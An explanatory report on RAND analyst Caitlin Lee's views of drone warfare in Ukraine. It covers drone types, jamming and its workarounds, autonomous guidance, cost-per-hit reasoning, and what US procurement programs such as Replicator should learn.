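# Caitlin Lee on drone warfare in Ukraine and its lessons for the United States

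## Who Caitlin Lee is and which drones the war in Ukraine uses

Caitlin Lee is a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization that does much of its work for the US government. She studies drones, military innovation and force planning, which means deciding what forces a country should buy and keep for the wars it may have to fight. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022, both armies have come to rely on drones, most of them cheap, in far greater numbers than in any earlier war. Lee is one of many analysts who have commented on how the two sides use them and what the United States should learn.

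### Lee's career and her remarks on Ukraine

Lee came to the subject as a reporter. As senior aviation reporter in the Americas bureau of Jane's Information Group, a publisher of defense news and reference works, she covered technology, budgets and strategy from the Pentagon and from airbases including Kabul, Kandahar and Bagram in Afghanistan, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's biography *Caitlin Lee*. Georgetown University's profile *Caitlin Lee* lists a decade at Jane's and six years in a first period at RAND. She has a master's degree in security studies from Georgetown, where she has also taught force planning, and a doctorate in war studies from King's College London.

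In May 2022, less than three months into the invasion, the Mitchell Institute (2022) announced a new Center for UAV and Autonomy Studies, led by Lee. (A UAV, or unmanned aerial vehicle, is a drone.) The institute is an affiliate of the Air and Space Forces Association, which promotes American air and space power. Neal Blue, whose company General Atomics builds the Predator and Reaper drones, provided the founding money. Lee said the center would help the Air Force and the Pentagon make the most of drones while "taking a clear-eyed view of the risks, costs and trade-offs". The announcement does not mention Ukraine. It draws on the American experience of the previous two decades, when the most important drones were large, expensive and few.

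By January 2024 she was back at RAND as director of its Acquisition and Technology Policy Program. According to RAND's *Acquisition and Technology Policy Program* page, the job is to help ensure that US and allied forces have the equipment their missions need, and the program's past work includes research on pairing autonomous drones with crewed aircraft to attack enemy air defenses. Georgetown's profile of Lee is out of date and places her at the Mitchell Institute. An undated profile from the Global and National Security Institute (GNSI) at the University of South Florida lists her as a non-resident senior fellow and as the RAND program's director. It is uncertain whether she was still director in late 2026.

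Lee has discussed Ukraine's drones in three items, none of which is a research study of the war. The earliest is the Mitchell Institute podcast *The Air Battle for Taiwan*, dated April 8, 2023. In it, she and Samuel Bendett, a Russia specialist at the Center for Naval Analyses, discussed how far Ukraine's lessons would apply to a war between the United States and China. In its summary of the episode, the Mitchell Institute wrote that it was too early to say definitively while the fighting continued.

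In a joint article of January 17, 2024, *Getting "Left-of-Launch" in the Counter-Drone Fight*, Lushenko and Lee (2024) argue for acting against the networks behind hostile drones before the drones take off. Paul Lushenko teaches at the US Army War College. The article is mostly about the Middle East and armed groups such as the Houthis and the Islamic State, and it mentions Ukraine only twice. In one of those passages, Lushenko and Lee write that drone operators often need combat training that state militaries are best placed to give. They are responding to the claim, which they say the war has made fashionable, that anyone can arm a drone and drop something on a tank.

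The third item is Lee's contribution to Kunertova, Pettyjohn and colleagues (2025), *Russian and Ukrainian Advantages in Drone Warfare*, a panel of June 10, 2025. The website War on the Rocks asked four experts to name an advantage that either Russia or Ukraine had.

Caitlin Lee testified at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's hearing *China's Evolving Counter Intervention Capabilities* (2024), which was about China and the Pacific, not Ukraine. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, a broad overview of RAND's drone research by Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), has six authors, and Lee is not one of them. She is also not Rob Lee, a former Marine at the Foreign Policy Research Institute who has spent long periods at the Ukrainian front and whose views on the drones used there often appear in the press.

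### The drones themselves

The American public formed its idea of a drone from the Predator and the Reaper, which crews fly from another continent. Jacquelyn Schneider, writing for the Hoover Institution, argues that this picture looks out of date because cheap quadcopters, mines and missiles now dominate the battlefield. Both armies in Ukraine also use uncrewed boats and ground vehicles, and *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, covers these together with aircraft. The arguments that concern Lee are about aircraft, which differ so much in range and price that few claims about "drones" in general are true of all of them.

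Small commercial drones are the cheapest to obtain. They are civilian aircraft, usually quadcopters, that soldiers use for scouting or for dropping small bombs. Models from the Chinese company DJI are the standard example. They have a range of a few miles and cost from several hundred to a few thousand dollars. At the start of the invasion, drones were used mostly to scout and to correct artillery fire. Both sides fly large numbers of commercial drones and depend on China for them. RUSI (2025), a London defense institute, attributes much of the change in how the war is fought to wide access to Chinese commercial drones and components. This dependence on China is one weakness of the drones, and the other is that their civilian radio links were not designed to withstand military jamming.

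A first-person-view (FPV) drone is also small, but the pilot steers it through its own camera, generally wearing goggles, and usually flies it straight into the target. FPV drones appealed to Ukraine partly because Russia was firing far more artillery, and Ukraine needed another way to destroy vehicles that it could get in large numbers. The KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) reports that in 2022 Russia fired 40,000 to 60,000 rounds a day, while Ukraine could manage 5,000 to 7,000. FPV drones cost roughly $200 to $1,000 each, according to figures given at CSIS's May 2025 event *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*. They usually reach about 6 to 12 miles, though their range has been growing. Russia adopted them too and now builds them on a similar scale. An FPV drone carries little, so its effects are local, and in its ordinary form it is useless once the pilot can no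 longer see through the camera.

A loitering munition, the next step up from an FPV drone, circles an area until it or its operator finds a target, and then dives. Russia's best-known model is the Lancet, and Ukraine has used the American Switchblade, among others. The larger ones reach a few dozen miles and cost tens of thousands of dollars, much less than a guided missile but many times more than an FPV drone. Price is their main weakness, since an army can buy dozens of FPV drones for the same money and will prefer them for any target FPV drones can reach.

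Ukraine's new "middle-strike" drones attack Russian supply trucks behind the front, beyond the range of most FPV drones, and have lately made that area much more dangerous. By late May 2026, the Ukrainian general staff was reporting more than 300 truck strikes a day, according to CEPA's *Europe Isn't Ready for AI Drones*. That is five times the daily average since 2022. The figure is Ukraine's own count of Russian losses, but even a much lower number would mean a serious problem for Russian supply.

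Long-range one-way attack drones are essentially slow, cheap cruise missiles that fly a preset route to a fixed target such as a power station or an oil depot. Russia uses the Iranian-designed Shahed, which it first imported and then mass-produced at home with smuggled Western electronics and Chinese parts, according to CSIS (2025). An early Council on Foreign Relations backgrounder lists the Shahed-136's range as 1,200 miles with 100 pounds of explosive. It costs $30,000 to $50,000, compared with more than $1 million for a Kalibr cruise missile, according to The Ukrainian Week.

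Christina Harward of the Institute for the Study of War, an American group that tracks the fighting daily, estimated that by June 2025 Russia could make about 2,700 Shaheds a month, along with 2,500 decoys meant to stretch the defense. The Kyiv Post reported her estimate in *Too High to Hit* (2025). President Volodymyr Zelensky counted more than 6,000 Russian drones launched in January 2026, so the estimate looks about right, and perhaps a little low for that winter.

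Ukraine has responded with its own long-range drones, such as the Liutyi and the FP-1. Its campaign began in earnest in 2024 and grew sharply in 2026. George Barros, also of the Institute for the Study of War, told Michigan Public (2026) that Ukraine could launch hundreds of long-range drones into Russia almost daily and that they did substantial damage.

One-way attack drones are slow, and anything that can reach their altitude can probably destroy them. In 2025 Russia began flying Shaheds higher, above the reach of the machine guns Ukraine had been using against them, so Ukraine turned to small interceptor drones. The Vandenberg Coalition (2026), an American advocacy group, says these interceptors down 70 percent of Shaheds and cost as little as $3,000 to $5,000 each. The group wants Washington to invest in Ukraine's defense industry, so its percentage may be a high estimate.

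### What jamming attacks

Nearly all of these aircraft depend on radio signals, and interfering with those signals is the cheapest way to attack them. Electronic warfare is the use of radio energy to detect, disrupt or deceive an enemy's communications, navigation and sensors. Jamming, its crudest and most common form, transmits enough noise to drown out the signal a receiver is meant to pick up. Spoofing, which is harder, sends a false signal that the receiver processes as real. A drone may depend on up to three separate signals, and losing each has a different effect.

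The control link carries the pilot's commands to the aircraft. If it fails, the drone flies on, hovers, returns home or falls, depending on how its makers set it up. Many control links hop rapidly between frequencies, so a jammer must either follow the hops or jam a broad band at once. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* found that Russian electronic warfare was much better at broad-band jamming than at systematic spoofing, and concluded that interference with control links had not broken Ukraine's small-drone fleet.

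Video travels the other way, from the drone's camera to the pilot. It requires far more data than the commands do and has to arrive without delay. GIS Reports calls it a persistent bottleneck for both sides, and each has made the other's video frequencies a prime target. Losing the picture wastes a scouting quadcopter's flight. It usually makes an FPV drone miss, especially if it happens in the last few seconds, because the pilot aims by the picture.

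The third signal is satellite navigation, such as GPS, which a drone uses to find its position. It is easy to jam because the signal comes from orbit and is very faint when it arrives. An FPV pilot who can see the ground can fly without it, but a one-way attack drone flying hundreds of miles at night cannot easily do so. Jamming and spoofing satellite navigation are therefore mainly defenses against long-range drones. They tend to push a drone off course instead of bringing it down at once, so a Shahed that misses a power station still comes down somewhere else.

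Armies have found ways around jamming. Some FPV drones trail a fiber-optic cable that carries commands and video, so there is no radio link to jam. Some have enough autonomy, meaning the ability to do a task without continuous human control, to hold a course or follow a target after losing the link. Others communicate through satellites. Ukraine can use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, but the Kyiv Independent reports that Russian forces have lost nearly all access to it.

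### The scale of drone use in 2026

Stacie Pettyjohn wrote in CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) that drones had changed the battlefield without giving either side a decisive edge. Human pilots flew most of them, few were networked together, and their effects were localized. The number of drones has grown a great deal since. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine made 4 million military drones in 2025 and plans to make 7 million in 2026, or about 19,000 a day. Peterson also gives the 7 million figure in *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine's Drone War* (2026), but as projected capacity. He counts at least 500 Ukrainian manufacturers, compared with at least 80 in the Council on Foreign Relations' early backgrounder.

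On June 4, 2026, Deputy Defense Minister Mstislav Banik said that Ukrainian industry could make as many as 20 million drones a year if allies paid for them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*. Only the 4 million figure counts drones already built, while the others describe a plan, a capacity or an offer to donors. Most of these drones are small aircraft for use near the front, so the totals are little guide to long-range strikes.

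The share of casualties that drones cause is harder to establish. The usual estimate is 70 to 80 percent of casualties at the front. ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War* uses the upper number to introduce a discussion with Rob Lee, who cautions against figures that circulate without a source. His caution is fair. Any count that starts from video will favor drones, because they film their own hits and artillery shells do not. It is also unclear how to classify a soldier wounded by a shell that a drone had guided to him. StrategyPage's *Record Ukrainian Drone Attacks In June* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 targets in a single month and killed or wounded nearly 30,000 Russian troops. If both numbers were right, about 85 percent of the hits would have caused no casualties. This is possible, since many of the targets would have been vehicles, equipment and other drones.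 It is reasonable to believe that drones now cause most front-line casualties, but the exact share is a wartime estimate that nobody has audited.

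## Russian and Ukrainian advantages, and how jamming creates demand for autonomy

On June 1, 2025, after 18 months of planning, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 FPV drones that its agents had smuggled into the country. The drones took off from hidden compartments in cargo trucks, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. Nine days later, War on the Rocks published the panel Lee contributed to and introduced it with this attack.

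### The attack on the air bases

Estimates of the damage differ by a factor of more than three. CNAS's *'Spider's Web' Warning* (2025) gives a low estimate of at least a dozen aircraft crippled, including around 10 percent of Russia's bombers. David Kirichenko of the Henry Jackson Society, a British research group, wrote that the attack disabled roughly a third of the strategic bombers and did $7 billion in damage. TRENDS's *Significance and Implications of Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb* gives the highest count, 41 aircraft destroyed or disabled, and lists five bases, while most accounts list four. Moscow denied any significant damage.

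The dozen is the safest of these figures. According to The Cipher Brief's *Ukraine's Defense May Hinge on Offensive Operations*, satellite images suggest damage to Tu-95 and Tu-22 bombers, both of which Russia has used to launch cruise missiles at Ukraine. Satellite images show burned-out bombers much more clearly than bombers with holes in their wings, so the true number may be higher. Even a dozen is a heavy loss, because Russia no longer builds either type. The quadcopters cost less than $1,000 each, or under $117,000 in total, excluding the cost of a year and a half of secret work.

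The pilots reportedly controlled the drones through Russia's 4G mobile network, possibly with some help from AI. If so, they avoided jamming by launching close to the target and using a signal that Russia had left on. Pilots at the front, where both armies jam heavily, rarely have that option.

### What the panelists saw as each side's advantage

Dominika Kunertova of the Atlantic Council, the panel's lead author, chose Ukraine. She named better allies and human ingenuity as its two strategic advantages, and described how its forces combine drones in the air, at sea and on land. She argued that the network behind the drones, which includes two-way satellite communications and Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines reports from many sensors for commanders, radically increases their value. She wrote that Russia was struggling to catch up with it.

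Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defense program at CNAS, named Russia's ability to scale up production of every type of drone as an advantage. She acknowledged that Ukraine had built more drones in 2024, about 2.5 million. But a Ukrainian soldier had told her that most were "hamburger", FPV drones made from cheap parts that the Russians easily countered. Russia was increasing its own FPV production and had sent more jam-resistant fiber-optic ones to the front.

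Lee's ranking of Ukraine ahead of Russia in drones built is open to dispute. At the CSIS event two weeks earlier, Samuel Bendett said that Ukraine had used about 1.5 million drones in 2024 and Russia probably up to 4 million. He was counting drones used rather than built, but that alone can hardly explain why his order is the reverse of hers. Her point about quality does not depend on the ranking.

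Kunertova and Pettyjohn were each asked for one advantage, so their answers are compatible. In an interview for The Cipher Brief's *What the US Can Learn from Ukraine's Drone Revolution*, Pettyjohn also described how Ukraine put air-to-air missiles on a drone boat and shot down at least one Russian helicopter, which she credited to both necessity and ingenuity. The rest of the War on the Rocks panel, including the answers by Lee and by MIT political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, is available only to the site's members. Lee made her case for autonomy in an earlier, publicly available interview, discussed below.

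Events in the rest of 2025 supported Pettyjohn's choice. In August the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) credited new Russian drone tactics with helping Russia advance on key Ukrainian towns. Battlefield air interdiction is the use of airpower against targets just behind the front, and Russia was now partly achieving its effects with drones. An elite Russian unit called Rubicon led the campaign against Ukrainian supply lines and trained other units. Yurii Fedorenko, a Ukrainian drone commander cited by the Atlantic Council, said Rubicon could expand with money and manpower that Ukraine could not match. Michael Kofman, an analyst of the Russian military, said in Hvylya's *15 Soldiers per Kilometer* that Ukraine had begun 2025 with big advantages in the "kill zone", the strip up to about 15 miles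 from the front where drones attack anything that moves. Ukraine lost some of those advantages over the year.

In 2026 the advantage shifted back toward Ukraine. Rob Lee told the Kyiv Independent that Russia's loss of Starlink was a game changer, and the newspaper also cited better Ukrainian tactics and Russian missteps in expanding its drone forces. Satellite communication was one of the strengths Kunertova had listed. George Barros was more restrained, describing "a marginal upper hand" for Ukraine in the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukrainian AI Drones Are Tearing Into Russian Logistics*. An advantage in this war seems to last months at most. A Ukrainian drone pilot who goes by "Jackie" told the Lawfare podcast that a week away from the front leaves a pilot about a week out of date.

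### Lee's argument about the link

Lee explained her thinking in a December 2022 interview with Breaking Defense, *For UAS to operate in contested airspace, autonomy is key*. (A UAS, or unmanned aircraft system, is a drone together with its ground equipment.) She was then at the Mitchell Institute, and the interview came four months before her podcast with Bendett. Most of the interview concerns a possible war with China. She starts with Ukraine and uses it as evidence that communication links fail, but she does not compare the Russian and Ukrainian drone forces.

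Lee said the life of a drone in Ukraine was "nasty, brutish, and short", with some estimates as low as nine days. She blamed electronic warfare as well as gunfire and missiles. Ground crews control the Reaper through a satellite link, and the war in Ukraine had shown that such links can be vulnerable to jamming. She said "the existence of the datalink itself is a vulnerability." A military can change the link, but then it has to worry about the enemy catching up.

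Lee thought this left two choices. A military can make the link very robust and keep fighting to maintain it, or it can let the machine make some decisions itself. She described the second choice as a range. At the low end, a drone recognizes a type of air defense system in its sensor data and alerts a human. Further along, it flies 200 nautical miles, searches for that system, deals with whatever it meets on the way and returns to report. Beyond that are swarms, in which many such drones divide the work among themselves.

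Lee's claim is more careful than the interview's headline. She said autonomy "is not a workaround", though it can reduce a force's reliance on communications. Drones in a swarm have to communicate with one another, and even a drone that picks its own target should at some point report the result of its attack to people. She also allowed that a drone might be so cheap that losing it to jamming hardly matters.

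Lee went further than many analysts do on lethal autonomy. Defense Department policy set conditions for building lethal autonomous weapons but did not prohibit them, and she saw "great advantages" in building them. Such weapons can act without waiting for a human to respond, which matters more once the enemy has them too. Her support was conditional on minimizing or eliminating harm to civilians and friendly troops, and she called the policy side "very fraught". She expected communications in a war with China to be contested, degraded and sometimes denied, and she thought the United States needed to make progress on autonomy before such a war.

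Lee was thinking mainly of aircraft that can fly hundreds of miles and, in some cases, are too valuable to lose. The armies fighting in Ukraine ran into the same problem with drones that cost a few hundred dollars.

A jammer near a vehicle cuts an FPV drone's video in the last seconds of flight, so the drone misses. In early 2024 CNAS (2024) still ranked electronic warfare as the most effective way to stop drones. One remedy is machine vision, software on the drone that recognizes images. The pilot marks the vehicle while the picture is still good, and the software stores the vehicle's appearance. The drone can then follow the vehicle, even if it moves, without the link that the jammer disrupts.

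The enemy can respond to homing guidance by moving its jammers. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Kateryna Stepanenko, 2025) reports that in the summer of 2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russia was placing its electronic warfare systems along the front line instead of near the targets. Ukrainian pilots then had trouble keeping the connection from launch. Guidance for the last few hundred yards doesn't help a pilot who loses the video feed before finding a target to mark. The drone would also have to navigate by itself and, if the link never returned, choose the target. This is the strongest reason to think that jamming pushes armies toward full autonomy rather than just better homing. The enemy can also fool the drone's camera with camouflage and decoys, which does not involve jamming specialists.

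### What a hit costs

Lee's nine-day figure suits drones that are meant to return. An FPV drone usually makes one attack, so a better measure for it is the cost per hit, which is the price of the drone divided by the share of drones that hit. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not Lee's.

Suppose a drone costs $500 and, under heavy jamming, hits its target 10 percent of the time. Each hit then costs $5,000. If $200 of guidance raises the rate to 40 percent, the drone costs $700 and each hit costs $1,750.

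| Illustrative case | Price of drone | Share that hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy jamming, no guidance | $500 | 10% | $5,000 |
| Heavy jamming, guidance that works well | $700 | 40% | $1,750 |
| Heavy jamming, guidance that works poorly | $700 | 12% | about $5,830 |
| Light jamming, no guidance | $500 | 40% | $1,250 |
| Light jamming, guidance that works well | $700 | 50% | $1,400 |

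Guidance pays for itself only if it raises the hit rate by a larger proportion than it raises the price. Here it raises the price by 40 percent, so under heavy jamming it has to raise the hit rate from 10 percent to more than 14 percent. Poor software doesn't raise the rate enough, and neither does good software where jamming is light, because the plain drone already hits often enough. So an army has little reason to buy guidance unless the enemy jams well and the software is good.

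The price per hit doesn't include the demands on drone crews. At a 10 percent hit rate, a crew flies ten drones for each hit, and at 40 percent it flies two or three. Crews are scarce and the enemy hunts them, so a commander might pay somewhat more per hit to expose them less.

### Fiber-optic cable as a way around jamming

The argument's weak point in mid-2025 was software quality. In a June 2 report for the Institute for the Study of War, Stepanenko found that neither army had used AI drones at scale. Russia's Lancet had an automatic lock-on mode as early as 2023, but footage from January 2024 shows one locking onto an armored vehicle, then veering off at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer that had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw". It usually worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances. On quadcopters it had trouble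 with moving targets, and the cameras of FPV drones could not recognize a target from 500 meters, about a third of a mile.

Both armies turned to a simpler solution, fiber-optic cable. Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at CSIS, said at the May 2025 event that the main function of AI on Ukrainian drones was to overcome jamming and spoofing, and that developers had turned to cable because AI was so hard. Ukrainian manufacturers were claiming ranges of up to 25 or 30 miles. Cable also provides a clearer picture than radio. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* notes that this helps pilots save their drones for real vehicles now that the battlefield is full of realistic decoys, and that the enemy has almost no chance of intercepting the signal.

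These drones first appeared in large numbers in August 2024, after Ukraine's incursion into Russia's Kursk region, according to Vlad Sutea's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (2026). Russia was ahead at first. In *Fiber optic drones could play decisive role in Russia's summer offensive* (2025), published a few days before the attack on the air bases, Kirichenko thought they were turning the war in Russia's favor, and Ukraine was racing to catch up in production. By February 2026, Sutea considered them critical for both armies.

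The fiber-optic cable is a very robust link, which is one of the two options Lee described. But it weakens her point that the enemy tends to catch up, because no improvement in jamming will defeat a cable. The defender has to shoot the drone down, catch it in a net or find the crew. For short-range attacks, cable met the demand that jamming created sooner and more reliably than AI did.

A cable has limits that software does not. The spool is heavy, so the drone carries a smaller warhead, and the line can snag or break. The most important limit is the cable's length. A drone attacking a truck 80 miles behind the front needs either a radio link that survives the whole way or some ability to operate without one. It is also likely to be a fixed-wing aircraft, the kind on which the Ukrainian manufacturer said homing already worked. These were reasons to expect guidance software to succeed at middle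 range first, and by 2026 it had.

### What the software does in 2026 and what people still decide

Since late 2025, Ukraine has attacked Russian supply convoys with semi-autonomous middle-strike drones. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, puts their range at about 20 to 125 miles. The best known is the American-developed Hornet, which costs less than $10,000 to produce, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. RSIS reports that outside analysts assessed 130 strikes on supply vehicles in May 2026, continuing a rise that began in January. In May, Russia also lost more territory than it gained, for the first time in any month in years.

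The 130 strikes are a small fraction of the more than 300 a day that the Ukrainian general staff was reporting in late May, a rate that would come to about 9,000 in a month, or some seventy times as many. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since RSIS covers one class of drone and only strikes that analysts could assess. It is unknown how many of the trucks in the general staff's count were hit by drones with AI guidance. The guidance also cannot account for all of the change at the front, because Russia lost Starlink in the same period and Ukraine was destroying Russian radar and electronic warfare sites, which is another way to counter jamming.

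A drone with autonomous guidance no longer needs its operator once it has locked onto a truck, but someone usually has to see the truck and choose it first. The Council on Foreign Relations article, by three former Pentagon officials, gives the example of Ukraine's TFL-1, for which a human chooses the target and the system can then continue if the link fails. Wong Yee Fay, the research intern who wrote the RSIS commentary, therefore goes too far in concluding that autonomous guidance makes a drone immune to jamming.

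Noah Sylvia found the same division of labor on visits to Ukraine. In RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, published on November 26, 2026, he writes that AI mostly does narrow tasks. It identifies and tracks objects in video, and it helps drones navigate where satellite signals or Starlink are unavailable. It is rarely used for more than that, especially for opening fire. For example, the Sky Sentinel gun turret can in theory shoot down Russian drones by itself, but crews rarely if ever use that mode. Technicians told him the mode was immature because they lacked good data to train it, and Russia keeps changing the drones it has to recognize. Remote operators therefore aim the turrets manually.

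On a typical guided flight in late 2026, people plan the mission and launch the drone. Software may hold the course when satellite navigation fails and point out possible targets in the video. A person decides what to attack, and software can then steer the drone over the last stretch. People judge the result afterward, often from another drone's camera. Many FPV drones have no such software, so their pilots steer them all the way.

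Sylvia argues more broadly that AI has mattered less to Ukraine's successes than connecting its systems and data, with Delta as the main example. His reason is that an AI model needs a steady supply of good data, which a force has only after it connects its sensors, and Ukraine's decentralized army often finds this difficult. Can Kasapoğlu of the Hudson Institute gives machine speed more prominence in *The Rise of Machine-Speed Adaptive Hyperwar*, but he too describes a network, one that fuses drones, combat data and human command into a single, very fast process. Sylvia is more persuasive on what AI does by itself, because he interviewed operators, who told him which functions they leave switched off. His account also supports Kunertova's answer of 17 months earlier. Lee's argument still holds, but with a narrower scope. Homing software helps a drone reach a truck through jamming, but someone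 still has to locate the truck first.

Some drones have reportedly selected targets without human control. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist described Russian drones that flew in groups of two to six, selected their own targets and needed no operator's approval to strike. According to Stepanenko, Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day as a test. The same month, Ukraine announced a "mothership" that carries two FPV drones up to about 185 miles and, its makers say, finds and attacks targets by itself. How autonomous either system was remained unclear. Bondar had written in CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that true autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. In the April 2026 episode of The AI Policy Podcast, *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, she concluded that Russia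 had likely fielded a fully autonomous system.

One such system does not establish a general practice, but jamming encourages wider use, because the earlier a jammer cuts the link, the more of the flight the drone must complete on its own. Amy McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting entirely. Lee saw the same incentives in 2022 and regarded them as a military advantage, provided that the weapons could spare civilians and friendly troops. A Lancet that mistakes a pile of debris for an armored vehicle does not meet that condition, and the Ukrainian crews who aim their turrets by hand evidently do not trust their software to meet it.

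## What the United States should learn about numbers, cost and adaptation

Lee's fullest statement of what Ukraine's drones should teach the United States is *Winning the Air Battle for Taiwan*, an article she wrote alone for War on the Rocks. It appeared on February 28, 2023, less than six weeks before her podcast with Samuel Bendett on the same subject. The Mitchell Institute's summary of the podcast left open how far the lessons apply to the Pacific, but in the article Lee argues firmly that the US Air Force should buy large numbers of cheap drones, and that these should be very different from Ukraine's.

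The article is a reply to Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco, who had proposed a strategy called air denial, in which an air force that cannot control the sky makes it too dangerous for the enemy to use, with air defenses at high altitude and cheap drones lower down. Bremer and Grieco thought Ukraine had shown that this works and wanted the US Air Force to make it a core mission, partly because the advanced aircraft needed to break through Chinese defenses were becoming unaffordable. In *3 lessons Taiwan should take from Ukraine's air war* (2022), Grieco and Julia Siegel of the Atlantic Council argued that Taiwan could copy Ukraine's tactics.

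Lee accepts that air denial might suit Taiwan, a weaker defender fighting over its own territory, but she rejects it for American forces. She writes that there is no evidence it deters anyone, since Russia invaded Ukraine, occupied land and went on bombing its cities. She also argues that American strategy requires stopping a Chinese invasion fleet before it can land enough troops to hold part of Taiwan. Contesting the air over the island is not enough for that, because US forces have to reach into heavily defended airspace and sink ships.

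Her second objection is much stronger. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that Ukraine had seven drone companies in 2022, which made about 5,000 drones that year. A drone force that hardly existed could not have deterred the invasion, so Ukraine is a poor test of whether a large one would. Lee also doubted that drones were contesting the air at low altitude, because they did not regularly shoot down Russian aircraft. That was fair in early 2023, but Ukraine has since built interceptor drones that bring down Shaheds in large numbers.

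### How many drones, and which kind

Lee argues for mass because she expects a war with China to destroy aircraft at a rate not seen since World War II, and the Air Force has fewer and fewer advanced aircraft to lose. In her written testimony of March 2024, *Countering China's Military Strategy in the Indo-Pacific Region*, she gave the example of the F-22 stealth fighter. The Air Force bought fewer than 200 of them, at about $350 million each. Only about 100 would be available for a Pacific war, which under ideal conditions would be enough to keep 30 in the fight at any one time.

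Cheap drones would give the United States more aircraft, but Lee's 2023 article set demanding requirements for them. Chinese missiles threaten the nearest American bases, so the drones would have to fly from farther away, and Mitchell Institute research suggested a minimum range of 1,000 nautical miles. The Turkish TB2 that Ukraine used early in the war has a range of about 100, and a DJI quadcopter stays up for 46 minutes. The drones would also need useful sensors or weapons and enough autonomy to keep working when the enemy jams their links. They could be hard to detect, or so cheap and numerous that the fleet could absorb losses. Lee saw value in both approaches, depending on what the drone was carrying.

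In her testimony, Lee proposes spreading hundreds of cheap autonomous drones over the Taiwan Strait to tell warships from the civilian vessels around them and relay the warships' positions to bombers and submarines. Citing RAND research, she writes that about 1,000 antiship weapons might be enough to destroy the invasion fleet if most of them went to the right ships. The drones would make these expensive weapons more effective, but Lee acknowledges that an unarmed drone can't attack the ships it finds and that the same money could buy more missiles. She still wanted the stealth bombers and submarines, and objected only to relying on them so heavily that they crowded out everything "small, many, and low-cost".

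In 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a Pentagon program to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems cheap enough to lose in combat within 18 to 24 months. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, describes it as an attempt to build on Ukraine's success with large numbers of cheap systems, adding the autonomy needed for an even more contested environment. In 2024 Lee told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that Replicator was "a very good signal" that the Pentagon was getting serious about mass, but that she had "serious concerns about the use cases". She said the case could be very strong if the drones were for Taiwan's forces, about 100 nautical miles from the enemy, but American forces would need different aircraft, with more range, payload and protection against electronic warfare.

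Lee was right to ask first what military problem the drones should solve, and the question came out of her research. In her testimony, she supports her view that successful innovation usually starts from a specific military problem by citing Grissom, Lee and Mueller's *Innovation in the United States Air Force*, a RAND study of six cases. A program can reach a target of "thousands of drones" without solving any problem in the Pacific.

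Replicator's deadline came in August 2025, when Brookings (2025) held a panel on it. It is unclear how many of the promised thousands had reached troops by then. The next big effort, Drone Dominance, is buying more drones. Public Spend Forum's *Drone & Autonomy Market Insights* reports that the program's third phase seeks about 60,000 one-way attack drones for $450 million, or $7,500 each. At that price they must be much closer to FPV drones than to Shaheds, though they cost at least seven times as much as the FPV drones used in Ukraine. The same page lists a request of $54.6 billion for uncrewed and autonomous systems in fiscal year 2027, which Congress had not appropriated. These figures are for orders and requests, and it is also unclear how many drones troops had received by late 2026 from either Drone Dominance or the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

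Even the orders are small by Ukrainian standards. The Pentagon planned to buy about 4,000 drones in 2025. Ukraine made 4.5 million FPV drones that year, by the Australian Army Research Centre's count, or about 12,300 a day. The planned American purchase equaled about eight hours of Ukrainian output, and the 60,000 drones in Drone Dominance's third phase would equal about five days.

This comparison makes the United States look worse than it is. A country at peace has no reason to buy drones as fast as a country whose army used more than 200,000 a month in 2025. Stockpiling them would also be unwise, because a drone bought today may be useless against next year's jamming. How quickly American factories could increase production and change what they make would be a better measure of readiness than the number of drones in storage.

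### What it costs to stop a cheap drone

In 2023 Lee wrote that new American drones would be "a tremendous wasted opportunity" if they did not turn the cost exchange in the United States' favor. The following winter, US Navy ships in the Red Sea were defending themselves and commercial shipping against Houthi drones with the Standard Missile 2, which cost roughly $2 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If a drone cost $20,000, each missile cost 100 times as much as its target.

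In March 2024, General Michael Kurilla, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, gave Congress the standard reply to concerns about the cost of shooting down drones. His example was a $1 million missile fired at a $20,000 drone, a ratio of 50 to 1. He said a worse outcome was "that $20,000 drone hitting a $2 billion ship with 300 sailors on it."

By Kurilla's reasoning, a missile is worth firing if it costs less than the damage a hit would do multiplied by the chance that the drone would otherwise hit. If a hit would destroy the $2 billion ship, a $2 million missile is worth firing at any drone with more than a 0.1 percent chance of hitting. If a hit would do only $100 million in damage, the threshold is 2 percent. Neither figure counts the sailors, whose lives would justify the shot by themselves, so a captain who sees a drone approaching should fire.

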